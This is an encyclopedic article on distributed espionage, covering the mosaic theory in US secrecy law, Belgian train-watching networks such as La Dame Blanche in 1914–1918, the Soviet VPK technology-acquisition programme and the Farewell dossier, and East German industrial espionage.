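# Distributed espionage: intelligence gathering split across many small actors

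## What distributed espionage is and why it is hard to detect

In distributed espionage, many people, accounts or machines each obtain a small piece of protected information for someone who combines the pieces elsewhere. The term is descriptive and has no legal standing. It covers operations as different as train-watching by civilians in occupied Belgium during the First World War and the copying of AI models through tens of thousands of online accounts.

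The more familiar kind of espionage depends on one well-placed agent, such as an official who copies a war plan. Access to the whole secret makes the agent valuable, but it also exposes him, because investigators can start with a short list of people who could have seen the plan. A distributed operation may offer no such list, because no participant ever had the plan. For example, one person noticed that staff at a depot had started working nights, and another heard that a supplier had run out of a certain cable.

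Intelligence officials have long relied on ordinary sources. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about which sources the CIA may keep secret, the U.S. Supreme Court cited testimony that Congress heard in 1947 while it was creating the agency. Allen Dulles, later the CIA's director, described travelling American businessmen and professors as one of the country's greatest repositories of intelligence. General Vandenberg, who ran the CIA's immediate predecessor, thought that roughly 80 percent of intelligence should come from open sources such as newspapers, technical surveys and radio broadcasts.

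In distributed espionage, a coordinator decides what information is wanted and divides the work among many collectors. Each collector, which may be a person, an account or a machine, gathers one part. This coordination distinguishes distributed espionage from many travellers independently talking about what they have seen.

### From the question to the answer

Such an operation has four parts: tasking, collection, transmission and fusion. In a hypothetical example, a foreign navy wants to know when a shipyard will finish a new submarine.

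Tasking means the instructions that tell a collector what to gather. Few people outside the yard could answer the navy's question, so the coordinator replaces it with smaller ones that many outsiders could answer: how full the car park is at night, whether the battery supplier has delivered, and whether the crew's families have begun renting houses near the base. A collector who knows only one of these questions may not realize that it concerns a submarine.

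Other people often stand between the coordinator and the collector. A handler directs and pays a human collector. An intermediary is a person or firm that keeps the coordinator and collector from identifying each other. Compartmentation means telling each participant only what they need to know for their own share of the work, so that an arrested collector can tell investigators very little. MKULTRA, the CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation behind the *Sims* case, shows how far these arrangements can reach, although it was not distributed espionage in the sense used here. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the agency contracted out some 149 subprojects involving at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. Because the CIA funded the work indirectly, many participants did not know they were dealing with the agency.

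Collection is the gathering of information, and it is usually the only part of the operation that the target's security staff could notice. They would see only ordinary things, such as a parked car, a phone call to a letting agent or a question to a salesman. Much of this is legal when someone does it alone and for private reasons.

The actors must then send back their shares, a step called transmission. Every report creates a contact between people or machines that are otherwise unconnected. Reports must also arrive in time to be useful, because a count of cars from last spring is of little use for dating a launch this autumn.

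Fusion combines the separate pieces into something more useful than any of them. Night work at the yard might mean a late repair job, but night work, a battery delivery and forty new tenancies near the base, all within six weeks, suggest that a boat will soon go to sea. Fusion also shows the coordinator which pieces are missing, which leads to new tasks for collectors.

### Four ways of dividing the work

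A coordinator can divide the work among several people. For example, four people who each live near a different gate of a shipyard can count the workers who use that gate, and only the sum of their counts gives the size of the workforce.

Division by time spreads one observation over many occasions. A different visitor photographs the dry dock each month for a year. No guard sees the same visitor twice, and the twelve pictures together show how fast the hull is being built.

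A single operator can divide the work across channels or accounts. For example, he might look up spare parts in a supplier's online catalogue through thirty customer accounts, using each for no more enquiries than a small workshop would make. The supplier's records would then show thirty ordinary customers instead of one person making an unusual number of enquiries.

When the coordinator divides the work by task, one collector might list engineers who have published on ship propulsion, another meet one of those engineers at a conference, a third rent a flat overlooking the slipway, and a fourth keep watch from it. These activities have so little in common that an investigator who knew about two might not connect them.

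Real operations mix these methods, and the risks depend on the mix. Dividing the work among people creates witnesses, any of whom may talk or prove unreliable. An operator can avoid this by using many accounts instead, but then the same operator is behind all of them.

### The detection threshold and its limits

Counterintelligence is the work of finding, stopping and exploiting other parties' espionage. Counterintelligence staff cannot investigate everybody, so in practice they have a detection threshold, the amount of suspicious activity by one collector that triggers an investigation. The threshold may be a number in software or a security officer's sense of what looks odd.

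Suppose an archive holds 10,000 technical documents and raises an alarm when a reader opens more than 200 in a day. A thief who copies everything in one day triggers the alarm, but a hundred readers who each copy a different 100 documents can take the whole collection without triggering it. The archive could lower its limit to 80. But if 300 honest readers also open more than 80 documents on a busy day, investigators would have 400 names, three quarters of them innocent, and could not tell the two groups apart from any single reader's record. In most real populations, the collectors would be a far smaller share than one quarter.

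Distributed espionage is hard to detect mainly because examining any one of these hundred readers does not reveal that they belong together. A better alarm that still examines each reader separately does not solve this problem.

This protection has a weakness, because somebody has to tell the hundred readers what to take, pay them and receive what they bring. That work leaves common traces, which are features that collectors share because somebody coordinates them. Payments may come from one source, visits may follow one timetable, or accounts may use one set of servers. Even a careful division of labour can leave a trace. Honest readers overlap a good deal because popular documents attract many people, so it is very strange for a hundred readers to cover the whole archive without ever choosing the same document. An investigator who pools the records can therefore reach a conclusion that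 no single record would support.

The intelligence each collector gathers must also be combined somewhere. That is the one place from which an investigator could see the entire operation, and adding collectors does not remove it. The trade-off is roughly that spreading the work reduces what each collector reveals, but the coordination it requires creates links that would not exist if one agent did everything. Which effect is larger depends on whether any defender can compare the collectors with one another.

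*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on American secrecy practice first published as an article in 1992, describes an American court case that raised almost exactly this problem. A newspaper reporter used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask for the Army's readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial judge ordered the release and observed that different people could get around the refusal by asking for one unit each. The Army answered in an affidavit that it would have uncovered such an attempt "at a very early stage" and would have withheld the individual ratings too.

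Nobody tested that confidence, though it is plausible, since 168 requests on one subject would all have gone to the same institution. The answer was also awkward for the Army, because if it would have refused individual ratings once it saw a pattern, it did not really regard each one as harmless. In 1982 the appeals court nevertheless reversed the order in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* and accepted that the ratings taken together could be secret.

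### The mosaic theory in American law

The reasoning that the Army relied on is known as the mosaic theory, the claim that pieces which are harmless one by one can reveal a secret when somebody combines them. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, separates two uses of it. As a statement of fact about the world it is uncontroversial. Usually, though, people offer it as an argument, typically for withholding something. (The word has other uses. Some American judges apply it to prolonged police surveillance, and some writers to a supposed Chinese style of espionage.)

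Lawyers usually trace the argument to three cases. The oldest is the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), in which the government wanted to enforce a secrecy agreement against Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who was writing about the agency. The judges upheld the agreement for classified information. In explaining why courts should not review the government's classification decisions, they remarked that what seems "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene. Later courts quoted this remark repeatedly, although it was about what judges are competent to decide, not about compilations of information.

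The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) supplied the image of the mosaic and a much better worked example. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had read their international messages without warrants. Over the years, other agencies had in fact given the NSA the names of about 1,200 American citizens to search for and had received about 2,000 reports in return. The plaintiffs asked the NSA to admit or deny that it had acquired their messages, and argued that disclosing this fact alone could hurt nobody.

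The judges called this naive. They reasoned that if a foreign organisation had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs and learned whose messages the NSA had acquired and whose it had missed, it could compare the circuits each plaintiff had used and work out which ones the agency was monitoring. Each answer would be nearly worthless alone, but the pattern could be revealing. This reasoning seems sound, but it allowed the government to withhold a fact the suit needed to proceed. The claims of warrantless interception therefore failed without anyone establishing in public whether they were true.

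In *Sims*, the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the theory. Two requesters had asked for the names of the researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, and the CIA withheld the names of all the researchers and 21 of the institutions. The Court let the agency withhold both sets of names because a knowledgeable observer who learned an institution's name could often deduce who had done the work there. The Court also gave an example that bears directly on tasking. If it became known that the CIA subscribed to an obscure but publicly available Eastern European technical journal, the subscription alone would show foreign governments what interested the agency.

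The executive branch's own rules recognize that unclassified items can reveal secrets when combined. Under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials could classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed "an additional association or relationship" that met the ordinary standards for secrecy and that the individual items did not otherwise reveal. The preceding order contained the same sentence, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when it reported that the Navy was telling its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

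### The case against the theory, and the government's reply

In a 2005 critique in the *Yale Law Journal*, David Pozen, then a law student, argued that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse, according to an interview with him on WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. The timing reflected the government's growing use of the theory against information requests since the attacks of September 2001, according to Just Security, an online law journal.

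A mosaic claim is very hard to falsify. To refute one, a requester would have to show that the missing piece completes no damaging picture, and he cannot do this without seeing the other pieces, which may be secret or in foreign hands. Even if an agency releases a document and nothing bad happens, it can always say that the adversary has not finished the picture yet.

The theory also has no natural stopping point. *Classification of Compilations of Information* relays a puzzle about missile silos. Suppose the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Is a list of 23 classified, or a list of 499? Any cutoff is arbitrary, and an official who fears blame for a leak has a strong reason to set it low. The theory therefore favours too much secrecy, even though its observation about information is true.

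The government replies that someone has to decide what must stay secret, and that judges are badly placed to do so. In *Sims*, the justices wrote that the Director of Central Intelligence knows "the whole picture" and that courts should defer greatly to his decisions. They also thought it conceivable that merely explaining why a piece must stay secret could give a foreign intelligence service valuable information.

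Both points have force, but neither answers the objection about incentives, because the official who sees the whole picture would also have to answer for a leak. An explanation also need not be public. In *Halkin* the trial judge read classified affidavits and heard the NSA's deputy director in private, without the plaintiffs' lawyers. In *Marchetti* one judge, Craven, had already proposed a rule between blind deference and a fresh decision by the court. He would presume that a classification is reasonable, but let a challenger overturn it with clear and convincing evidence that it is arbitrary. That looks like the better rule, even if few challengers could gather such evidence.

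### When every piece is public

The hardest test for the theory is a picture made entirely of published information, and the Defense Department's indexes of its technical reports came close to that. The department issued the indexes for years. Some of the reports were classified, but their titles were not. It later began to classify the indexes because it believed that the titles together revealed the direction of military research. In 1976 a court ordered it to release every unclassified entry, which in effect meant the whole index. In 1987 an appeals court was more sympathetic to the department, but sent the case back to determine whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue available in public libraries. By then the department had replaced the publication with a less detailed one. The trial court refused to order the release of the older issues, and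 *Classification of Compilations of Information* records no written opinion.

Even if the answer was yes for every entry, the 2009 order would still seem to permit secrecy, since a trend is a relationship that no single title reveals. The chapter rejects that secrecy, relying on what classifiers call the keystone principle, that nobody can divide a secret completely into unclassified parts. On this principle, if harmless-looking parts do yield a secret, someone made a mistake earlier by not classifying at least one of them. The chapter also argues that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, so releasing many of them does zero damage too.

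The arithmetic is weak because it assumes that damage adds up item by item. According to the mosaic theory, it does not, and the silo list suggests that the theory is right. The practical argument is much stronger. A foreign service could send clerks to the library to compile the same index, so classifying the department's copy only makes the service do that work itself and perhaps denies it the assurance that the list is complete and official. In 1956, a Defense Department committee made up largely of retired senior officers had already called classifying such compilations an "attempt to do the impossible".

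The theory therefore describes this case accurately but does not justify secrecy. The trend in the titles is real, and a reader of any one title would miss it, but once the titles are published, their publisher cannot control who combines them, so any protection has to come earlier. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear weapons programme, advised its classifiers on shipping records that individually showed trivial quantities but together showed a significant total. They were to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest, even though this meant classifying papers that would tell a reader almost nothing.

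## Train watchers in occupied Belgium, 1914–1918

The German army that occupied Belgium in the First World War could not hide its trains, which ran day and night past the windows of people who hated the occupation. A single train revealed little, but the totals from several lines over several days showed where the army was sending its divisions. Allied intelligence services therefore recruited Belgian and French civilians to count the trains.

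They had few other ways of finding out. Jeffery's *MI6*, the authorised history of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, quotes George Macdonogh, the head of intelligence at British headquarters in France, who by November 1914 found it "practically impossible to get anything through the front". Trenches then ran from the sea to Switzerland, so reports had to travel from Belgium through the neutral Netherlands to England.

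### The watchers and their numbers

Historians give similar counts of the people involved. Debruyne (2014), in *Espionage*, gives more than 6,400 Belgian and French citizens in over 250 networks, and Debruyne (2016), in *Resistance (Belgium and France)*, gives at least 6,500. The Low Countries (2024) gives about 7,000 agents in some 300 services. Most networks were small. According to Debruyne (2015), in *Maître chez soi*, the Belgian army's intelligence service ran 38 networks with almost 700 agents, an average of fewer than 20 each. Only about ten networks ever had more than a hundred members.

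The Lambrecht service was one of the small services. Dieudonné Lambrecht, part-owner of a precision machinery factory in Liège, ran about thirty agents for a British army office in Folkestone, mostly along the railway line from Aachen through Liège to Namur. The Germans arrested and executed him in 1916. His cousin Walthère Dewé, an engineer, took over what was left and built it into La Dame Blanche, "the White Lady", with Herman Chauvin, also an engineer, and Jean Desonay, a Jesuit priest. They named the network after a ghost whose appearance was supposed to announce the fall of the Hohenzollerns, Germany's ruling family.

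In July 1917 La Dame Blanche attached itself to the British secret service's office in Rotterdam, which gave it money and instructions until the end of the war. Richard Tinsley, a former merchant navy officer, ran the office. Henry Landau, an artillery officer in his twenties, ran its military side and was the network's handler.

Landau later published memoirs, and his figures need checking. *How Spies Work*, a 1939 newspaper article on Papers Past that summarises one of the books, credits his service with more than 2,000 agents during the last two years of the war. *La Dame Blanche*, a short scholarly history by Decock (2014), counts 1,084 official members at the end of the war and about 1,100 recruits in all. Landau's figure may include other networks, but it is too high for the White Lady alone. The 1939 article also lists Lambrecht among the White Lady's agents, although he died before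 the network existed.

Even Decock's total overstates the number of people who watched trains, because about 400 members belonged to a separate service that travelled the country observing roads, airfields and other army sites, and others carried or typed reports. Decock does not say how many observation posts there were, but says they stood on the main railways and eventually covered nearly all the occupied territory. For scale, an earlier network of Tinsley's had a little over forty posts and about 200 agents.

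More than 300 of the network's members were women, and 8 percent were Catholic clergy. Land of Memory, a remembrance website, reports that women held 50 of the 128 places on the council that directed the network. Whole families joined some networks. According to Debruyne, they acted out of patriotism and hatred of the occupier, though they also received money to help them through the occupation. They were useful because of where they lived or worked, as are people who are paid to watch airfields and railways today.

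### What the counts could show

Train-watching worked because the German army moved whole units together. Smith explains in *Six*, a history of the British intelligence service, that a regiment and its equipment filled one train or sometimes several. The types of wagon showed whether infantry, cavalry, artillery or engineers were on board. If a watcher also made out the insignia on a uniform or vehicle, analysts could identify the exact unit.

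The figures in this example are invented, but the method is the one these histories describe. At 3.40 one morning, a watcher near Liège sees a westbound train with one passenger carriage, thirty covered wagons of soldiers, eight wagons of horses and five flat wagons loaded with carts and field kitchens. An analyst can reasonably conclude that the train is carrying infantry. He cannot tell whether the men are reinforcing the front or replacing others who are about to leave it, and he does not know which way the train went after Liège.

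Suppose that on a normal day ten troop trains pass Liège going west. Five continue past Namur towards Champagne, and five past Ghent towards Flanders. Two loaded troop trains a day come back east. Then the daily reports change:

| Day | Liège, westbound | Namur, towards Champagne | Ghent, towards Flanders | Liège, eastbound and loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 22 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
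| 2 | 22 | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 13 | 2 |

Over the first three days, 36 extra trains pass Liège. Over all four days, 36 extra trains pass Ghent and none pass Namur, so the whole movement has gone to Flanders. Judging by the wagon types, 22 trains carry infantry, ten carry artillery and four carry engineers and supplies. Replacements for casualties would not bring their own guns, so this looks like a complete division, a formation of many thousands of men that can fight on its own. Eastbound traffic has not changed, which suggests that no division has left in exchange. If one watcher also read a regiment's number, the analyst could look it up in the order of battle (the list of enemy units and their last known positions) and learn which division had moved and from where.

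No single watcher could have worked this out, because those at Liège did not know the destination and those at Ghent did not know that the trains had come from the east. The watchers at Namur saw nothing unusual, but their report mattered as much as the others because it ruled out Champagne. La Dame Blanche had its posts watch in both directions and through the night because a gap in the record would have looked the same as a quiet line.

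In May 1915, according to Smith, the Lambrecht service detected several German divisions on their way from the Serbian front to Flanders. Later that year it picked up heavy traffic from the east towards Champagne, and the French, who were planning an attack there, brought it forward. Early in the war, consular officials in the Netherlands passed on stories of "enormous concentrations" of German troops in Belgium. Macdonogh used train counts from quiet lines to show that many of these reports were false, and he believed that German propagandists had planted the stories.

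The example assumes that every report is independent, which was often untrue. By early 1915 the British had three rival organisations working in the Low Countries, the French and Belgians had their own, and agents sometimes worked with more than one. If two services forwarded the same watcher's count, headquarters might take the second report as confirmation of the first. Reginald Drake, a senior intelligence officer quoted by Jeffery, complained of this "apparent confirmation". In November 1915 Macdonogh gave each British service its own zone, which Drake considered unsound because it could keep a network away from valuable information. The problem is hard to solve because hiding the collectors' identities protects them but also makes it harder to notice that two reports come from the same person.

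From 1915 Laurence Oppenheim, the British military attaché in The Hague, did most of the work of combining the watchers' reports for Tinsley's office. One of Tinsley's officers described him as an expert at judging the exact volume of a troop movement from these reports. Oppenheim also told Tinsley which information was still missing.

### Battalions, letter boxes and couriers

La Dame Blanche organised itself like an army, with three battalions centred on Liège, Namur and Charleroi. Its reports moved through "letter boxes", which were private houses where one member left papers for another to collect. Each battalion had a secretariat, where the commander checked the reports and others typed them. Special couriers then took them to a last letter box near the Dutch frontier.

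The couriers and letter-box keepers knew only their own duties, and the rules forbade them to try to find out who else belonged. These details come from Landau, as reported in the 1939 article. Decock describes the same main features, including checks inside the network, a separate courier service and cells that knew little of one another. Military discipline probably suited people who had to obey superiors they might never meet. After the war the British War Office gave every member a certificate of honour, but Belgium never fully recognised them because they had worked for a foreign power.

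The British took over the reports at the frontier letter box. The Germans had built an electrified fence along the whole border, partly to stop information from getting out. Some British couriers crossed it at night in rubber gloves and socks. Bargemen with German permission to sail between Rotterdam and Antwerp carried other reports, and farm labourers with fields beside the fence threw messages over it when the sentry looked away.

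A report often took three or four days to reach Landau, which would have been too slow for news of a raid. He did not regard the delay as a problem, because the Germans needed weeks to assemble the troops for an offensive.

### How the Germans broke the networks

A Belgian could watch trains from a window beside the railway without doing anything unusual. But every network had to send somebody to the frontier fence with its reports, and anyone carrying a packet of train times there was plainly a spy. Debruyne relates that German counterintelligence agents exploited this by offering themselves to the networks as skilled border guides. A network that accepted their help was handing its reports directly to the police.

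The best-documented collapse is that of Tinsley's earlier network, which had forty posts. Its reports went to an agent named Frankignoul in Maastricht, just inside the Netherlands, in a secret compartment on a tram that crossed the border. This meant no agent had to travel with the papers, but the network had no other route if the Germans discovered this one. Frankignoul had also let his agents learn one another's identities.

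In 1916 the Germans intercepted a batch of reports, which let them arrest nearly all the agents. By August no more information was coming out, and on 16 December the Germans executed eleven members of the network at Hasselt. In Jeffery's account, the Germans uncovered the network through its communications rather than by spotting anyone counting trains. He blames its collapse on the single route, excessive centralisation and the agents' knowledge of one another.

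It is less certain how the Germans found Lambrecht. According to the 1939 article, he often acted as his own courier, carrying reports into the Netherlands on tissue paper sewn inside the cloth buttons of his clothes. This was the service's most dangerous job, and he was doing it although he knew more about the service than anyone else. The courier work is therefore a likelier cause of his arrest than the train watching, though this is an inference. It fits with the fact that Desonay, evidently the priest whom Smith lists among Lambrecht's first recruits, was still free to help found the successor service.

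La Dame Blanche suffered much less. Decock records ten cases in German courts, with 45 members arrested and two executed. The arrests amounted to about 4 percent of the membership, an average of four or five people per case. Decock does not explain what exposed each group, but the small numbers suggest that the police usually could not trace the rest of the network from the people they caught. He credits careful selection and compartmentation.

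He is probably right, although comparing two networks can't prove it. La Dame Blanche may also have been lucky, and it operated for only part of the occupation. But its members did the same kind of watching as Frankignoul's under the same occupation, and the clearest known difference between the networks is how much their members knew about one another. The police did great damage to other networks. Debruyne notes that many lasted only a few months and that the Germans executed 277 people in the occupied territories, mostly for espionage.

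### The 70 per cent estimate

Accounts of La Dame Blanche often credit it with supplying 70 per cent of Allied intelligence, but they disagree about which intelligence the figure covers. The Spectator reports an estimate that, by 1918, the network supplied 70 per cent of the tactical intelligence reaching army headquarters from behind the lines. Biteback Publishing, in promotional text about Landau's work, applies the figure to all Allied intelligence on the German forces and attributes it to Mansfield Cumming, the head of the British secret service.

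The wider claim is hard to believe, because the Allies also learned about German forces from aerial photographs, prisoners, deserters and intercepted messages, and these are very unlikely to have made up only 30 per cent between them. The narrower claim is plausible. According to Klinkert (2017), in *Intelligence and Espionage (The Netherlands)*, William Robertson, the professional head of the British army, thought in 1917 that almost all of the army's best secret service information came through the Netherlands. La Dame Blanche was by far the largest network using that route.

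But Cumming was not a neutral judge. The War Office repeatedly tried to take over his service, and The Cipher Brief's *MI6's Secret Weapon* credits the network's results with helping him keep it independent. His arithmetic can no longer be checked, either. Jeffery found that government departments normally destroyed the original reports after using them. Many of the secret services' own archives have not survived.

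It is unclear what he would have counted. A note that nothing unusual passed Namur on Tuesday is one report, and so is the German army's complete postal directory, which listed every unit and which Landau bought from a deserter for £100. If reports were counted by number, people who wrote down trains day and night would supply a very large share, whatever the reports' value. The authorised history itself, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *Behind enemy lines*, calls La Dame Blanche the most successful single British human intelligence operation of the war. That claim is easier to defend because it compares the network only with other British operations that relied on human agents.

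## The Soviet list of wanted technology

While the Belgian train watchers all helped to answer one question, the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology had thousands, on subjects from torpedoes to rolled steel. Few intelligence officers could have known which of them mattered to a radar designer in Moscow, so the government let the designers ask the questions. The Military-Industrial Commission, usually known by its Russian initials VPK, brought together the ministers of the main defence industries. Every year it gathered their requests, set money aside for them and divided them among many collectors.

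Much of the public description of this system comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper that names no author. The CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy and wrote in an accompanying letter that the recipient might find "the graphics and style familiar".

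### From request to evaluation

The cycle began in the design bureaus of twelve industries that worked for the military. Each bureau wrote down the documents it wanted or the machines it needed a sample of. The entries could be very specific. In the mid-1970s the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for technical documents on three models of IBM's 370 computer, with operating system data no older than 1974. The entry listed the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, as the collector and IBM as the source. Some entries also listed the person who had the item.

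The VPK then decided which requests to approve, how urgent each one was and how much the collector could spend. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. It allotted over 50,000 roubles for documents on the American space shuttle's control system, and more than 1.25 million for an MK 46 torpedo.

Many of the requests then went to the KGB and the GRU (military intelligence), which passed some on to the allied services of Eastern Europe. Others went to the Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations and the State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT). Several collectors sometimes received the same request. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the GKNT turned to the intelligence services when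 it could not get something openly or legally.

The GKNT also housed a Technical Center, which a declassified American assessment in the National Archives describes as the central clearing house. It handled the ministries' requests and the material the collectors brought back. The ministries evaluated what they received and estimated how much research it had saved them. The VPK used these evaluations to compile an annual report for the Council of Ministers and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies for the collectors' headquarters. Unmet requests usually stayed on the list.

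A separate programme bought production machinery in bulk, often through private dealers. A dealer found the goods, set up front companies and arranged the shipping, usually for one deal or a short series of deals. He often met his customers in Moscow, where Western police could not watch them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries involved in such trade. This gave Soviet officials considerable protection, because arresting a dealer exposed his own network but little of the wider programme.

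### What the collectors brought back

During the five-year plan of 1976–80, the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements. They delivered over 30,000 pieces of hardware and more than 400,000 documents. By the early 1980s they were delivering about 100,000 documents a year, but military research projects used only about 20 percent of the documents and half the hardware. The Soviets judged only 5 to 10 percent of the requirements met under the plan, or between 175 and 350, to be among the most significant.

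About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified. From the mid-1970s, studies by NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and the Commerce Department sold technical reports to anyone who asked. The VPK also picked out at least 35 scientific conferences in advance. The 1985 paper makes the mosaic argument that abstracts in public databases could together reveal American strengths and vulnerabilities. It suggests keeping sensitive entries out of the databases, but says this might also slow American research.

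Secrecy still mattered despite the large unclassified share. Western governments probably controlled, embargoed or classified about 76 percent of the material that the Soviets valued most. The Academy, the GKNT and the foreign economic committee satisfied about 20 percent of all the requirements that collectors fully met, but only about 5 percent of the most significant ones. The intelligence services and their allies helped meet about 90 percent of those. The comparison is imperfect because KGB and GRU officers also collected papers at open conferences.

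Visiting scientists posed a harder problem. About 2,000 Soviet-bloc citizens a year came to the United States for reasons other than tourism. The paper found a rough correlation between what the VPK wanted from a university and how many bloc scientists in those fields visited it, but reported little evidence that anyone had assigned particular scientists to collect information. A metallurgist would visit a good metallurgy department anyway, so the correlation could justify a closer look at a programme of visits but not an accusation against one visitor.

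All these totals come from Soviet officials' reports on their own programme. The paper says that managers tended to inflate savings, but it still calls the overall estimate conservative. It was written to persuade Western governments to tighten their controls, and understating the programme would not have served that purpose. The counts of documents and requirements are probably more reliable than the claims about years and roubles saved.

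### What Vetrov gave away

American officials had seen parts of the programme long before they saw the list. Gus Weiss, an economist who worked on technology policy in the White House under Nixon and Reagan, describes several examples in *Duping the Soviets* (1996), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In the 1970s, about a third of a 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading Soviet computer specialists obtained a visa to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to their itinerary.

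When Weiss and a few colleagues argued that these incidents were part of one plan, intelligence officials replied that there was no evidence of it. They were wrong, but their answer was reasonable at the time. Weiss responded that a lack of evidence does not make something untrue, but that argument could justify almost any suspicion.

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB engineer who evaluated material collected by Line X, the officers abroad who worked for Directorate T, the KGB's science and technology branch. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a Frenchman named Prévost, who had ties to French counterintelligence, had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. In 1981 Vetrov began giving French counterintelligence KGB documents, about 4,000 in all, under the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him that July.

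The documents included reports on what Directorate T wanted, what it had obtained and what it still lacked. They also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained over 100 leads that could help identify people those officers had recruited. The Americans estimated that Directorate T had nearly 300 officers abroad, so one man had exposed most of them.

Vetrov worked where the results came together, so compartmentation in the field could not stop him from betraying collectors who had never heard of one another. Unlike the German police who hunted La Dame Blanche, he did not need to trace one collector to the next.

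The unmet requests were themselves valuable. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court had worried that a single journal subscription might reveal what interested the CIA. Vetrov's documents revealed what interested a whole military industry. The KGB could replace an officer whose name had leaked more easily than it could change what a radar designer needed.

Weiss writes that Line X had fulfilled between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, while the 1985 paper says that collectors wholly or partly met about one-third of the VPK's requirements each year. These figures may be compatible, because Line X was only one collector and unmet requests carried over. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would have met about 70 percent of any year's new requests after three years.

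### Expulsions and altered goods

The CIA sent its deputy director to Europe to brief allied governments on Line X. About 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were then expelled or exposed, by Weiss's count. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that 25 countries expelled 141 Soviets in 1983 alone, though it doesn't say how many of them Vetrov had named.

Weiss's claim that Line X collapsed in Europe is plausible, but his claim that the core of Soviet technology collection never recovered is doubtful. He concedes that some military intelligence (GRU) officers escaped exposure, and the 1985 paper estimates that the GRU had probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several important defence ministries. The paper also projected that collectors would meet more than 5,000 requirements in 1981–85, up from 3,500 in the previous plan. It does not describe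 a collapsed programme, although some of its data must predate the expulsions.

The other response was to supply the Soviets with some of the listed items they were still looking for, altered to pass inspection and fail later. Weiss proposed this to CIA director William Casey in January 1982. Casey agreed, and American companies helped prepare the goods. According to Weiss, doctored computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

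Weiss thought the plan would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. The most damaging consequence of losing a list of requests is that the collectors may keep working without any sign of trouble while the other side chooses some of what they find.

It is uncertain how much damage the altered goods did. Weiss was describing his own idea, and he gives no measure of the losses. He also says that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, whereas the 1985 paper says the shuttle documents saved Soviet engineers years of work. If Weiss is right, the paper's writers either did not know about the deception or chose not to reveal it.

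The best-known story about the operation is disputed. In a column printed in the Taipei Times (2004), William Safire, who had worked with Weiss under Nixon, wrote that CIA computer sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Weiss's article, published eight years earlier, says the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a pipeline but doesn't mention an explosion. Secrecy might explain the omission, though he was willing to disclose the rest of the operation.

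The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov before most of this happened, in 1983 according to Weiss and in 1985 according to other accounts. He had killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park, and the investigators who arrested him also discovered his espionage.

### What espionage was worth to East Germany

The Soviet figures show how much the collectors delivered, but give little evidence of whether it made the economy more productive. East Germany offers a better test because the records of its foreign intelligence service survived. The service also worked from requests. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and the application received a number that identified the firm, the year for delivery and the request. Several agents then supplied parts of what the firm had requested.

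In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (*American Economic Review*, 2020), Glitz and Meyersson used these records to estimate the economic return. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data in detail. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. The median informant delivered four pieces, and the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords attached to each piece to assign it to one or more of 16 industries.

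They then compared productivity in the same industries in East and West Germany. Their measure was total factor productivity, the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each industry:

change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (reports ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × ln(W/E) + industry and year effects + error

W and E are West and East German productivity. The change on the left covers the next three years, and the reports are from the previous three. The patent gap is the difference in patent applications relative to output, a proxy for ordinary research. A negative ρ means the productivity gap tended to narrow after more reports arrived.

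In the published version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson found that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of reports narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points, measured in logarithms. They estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

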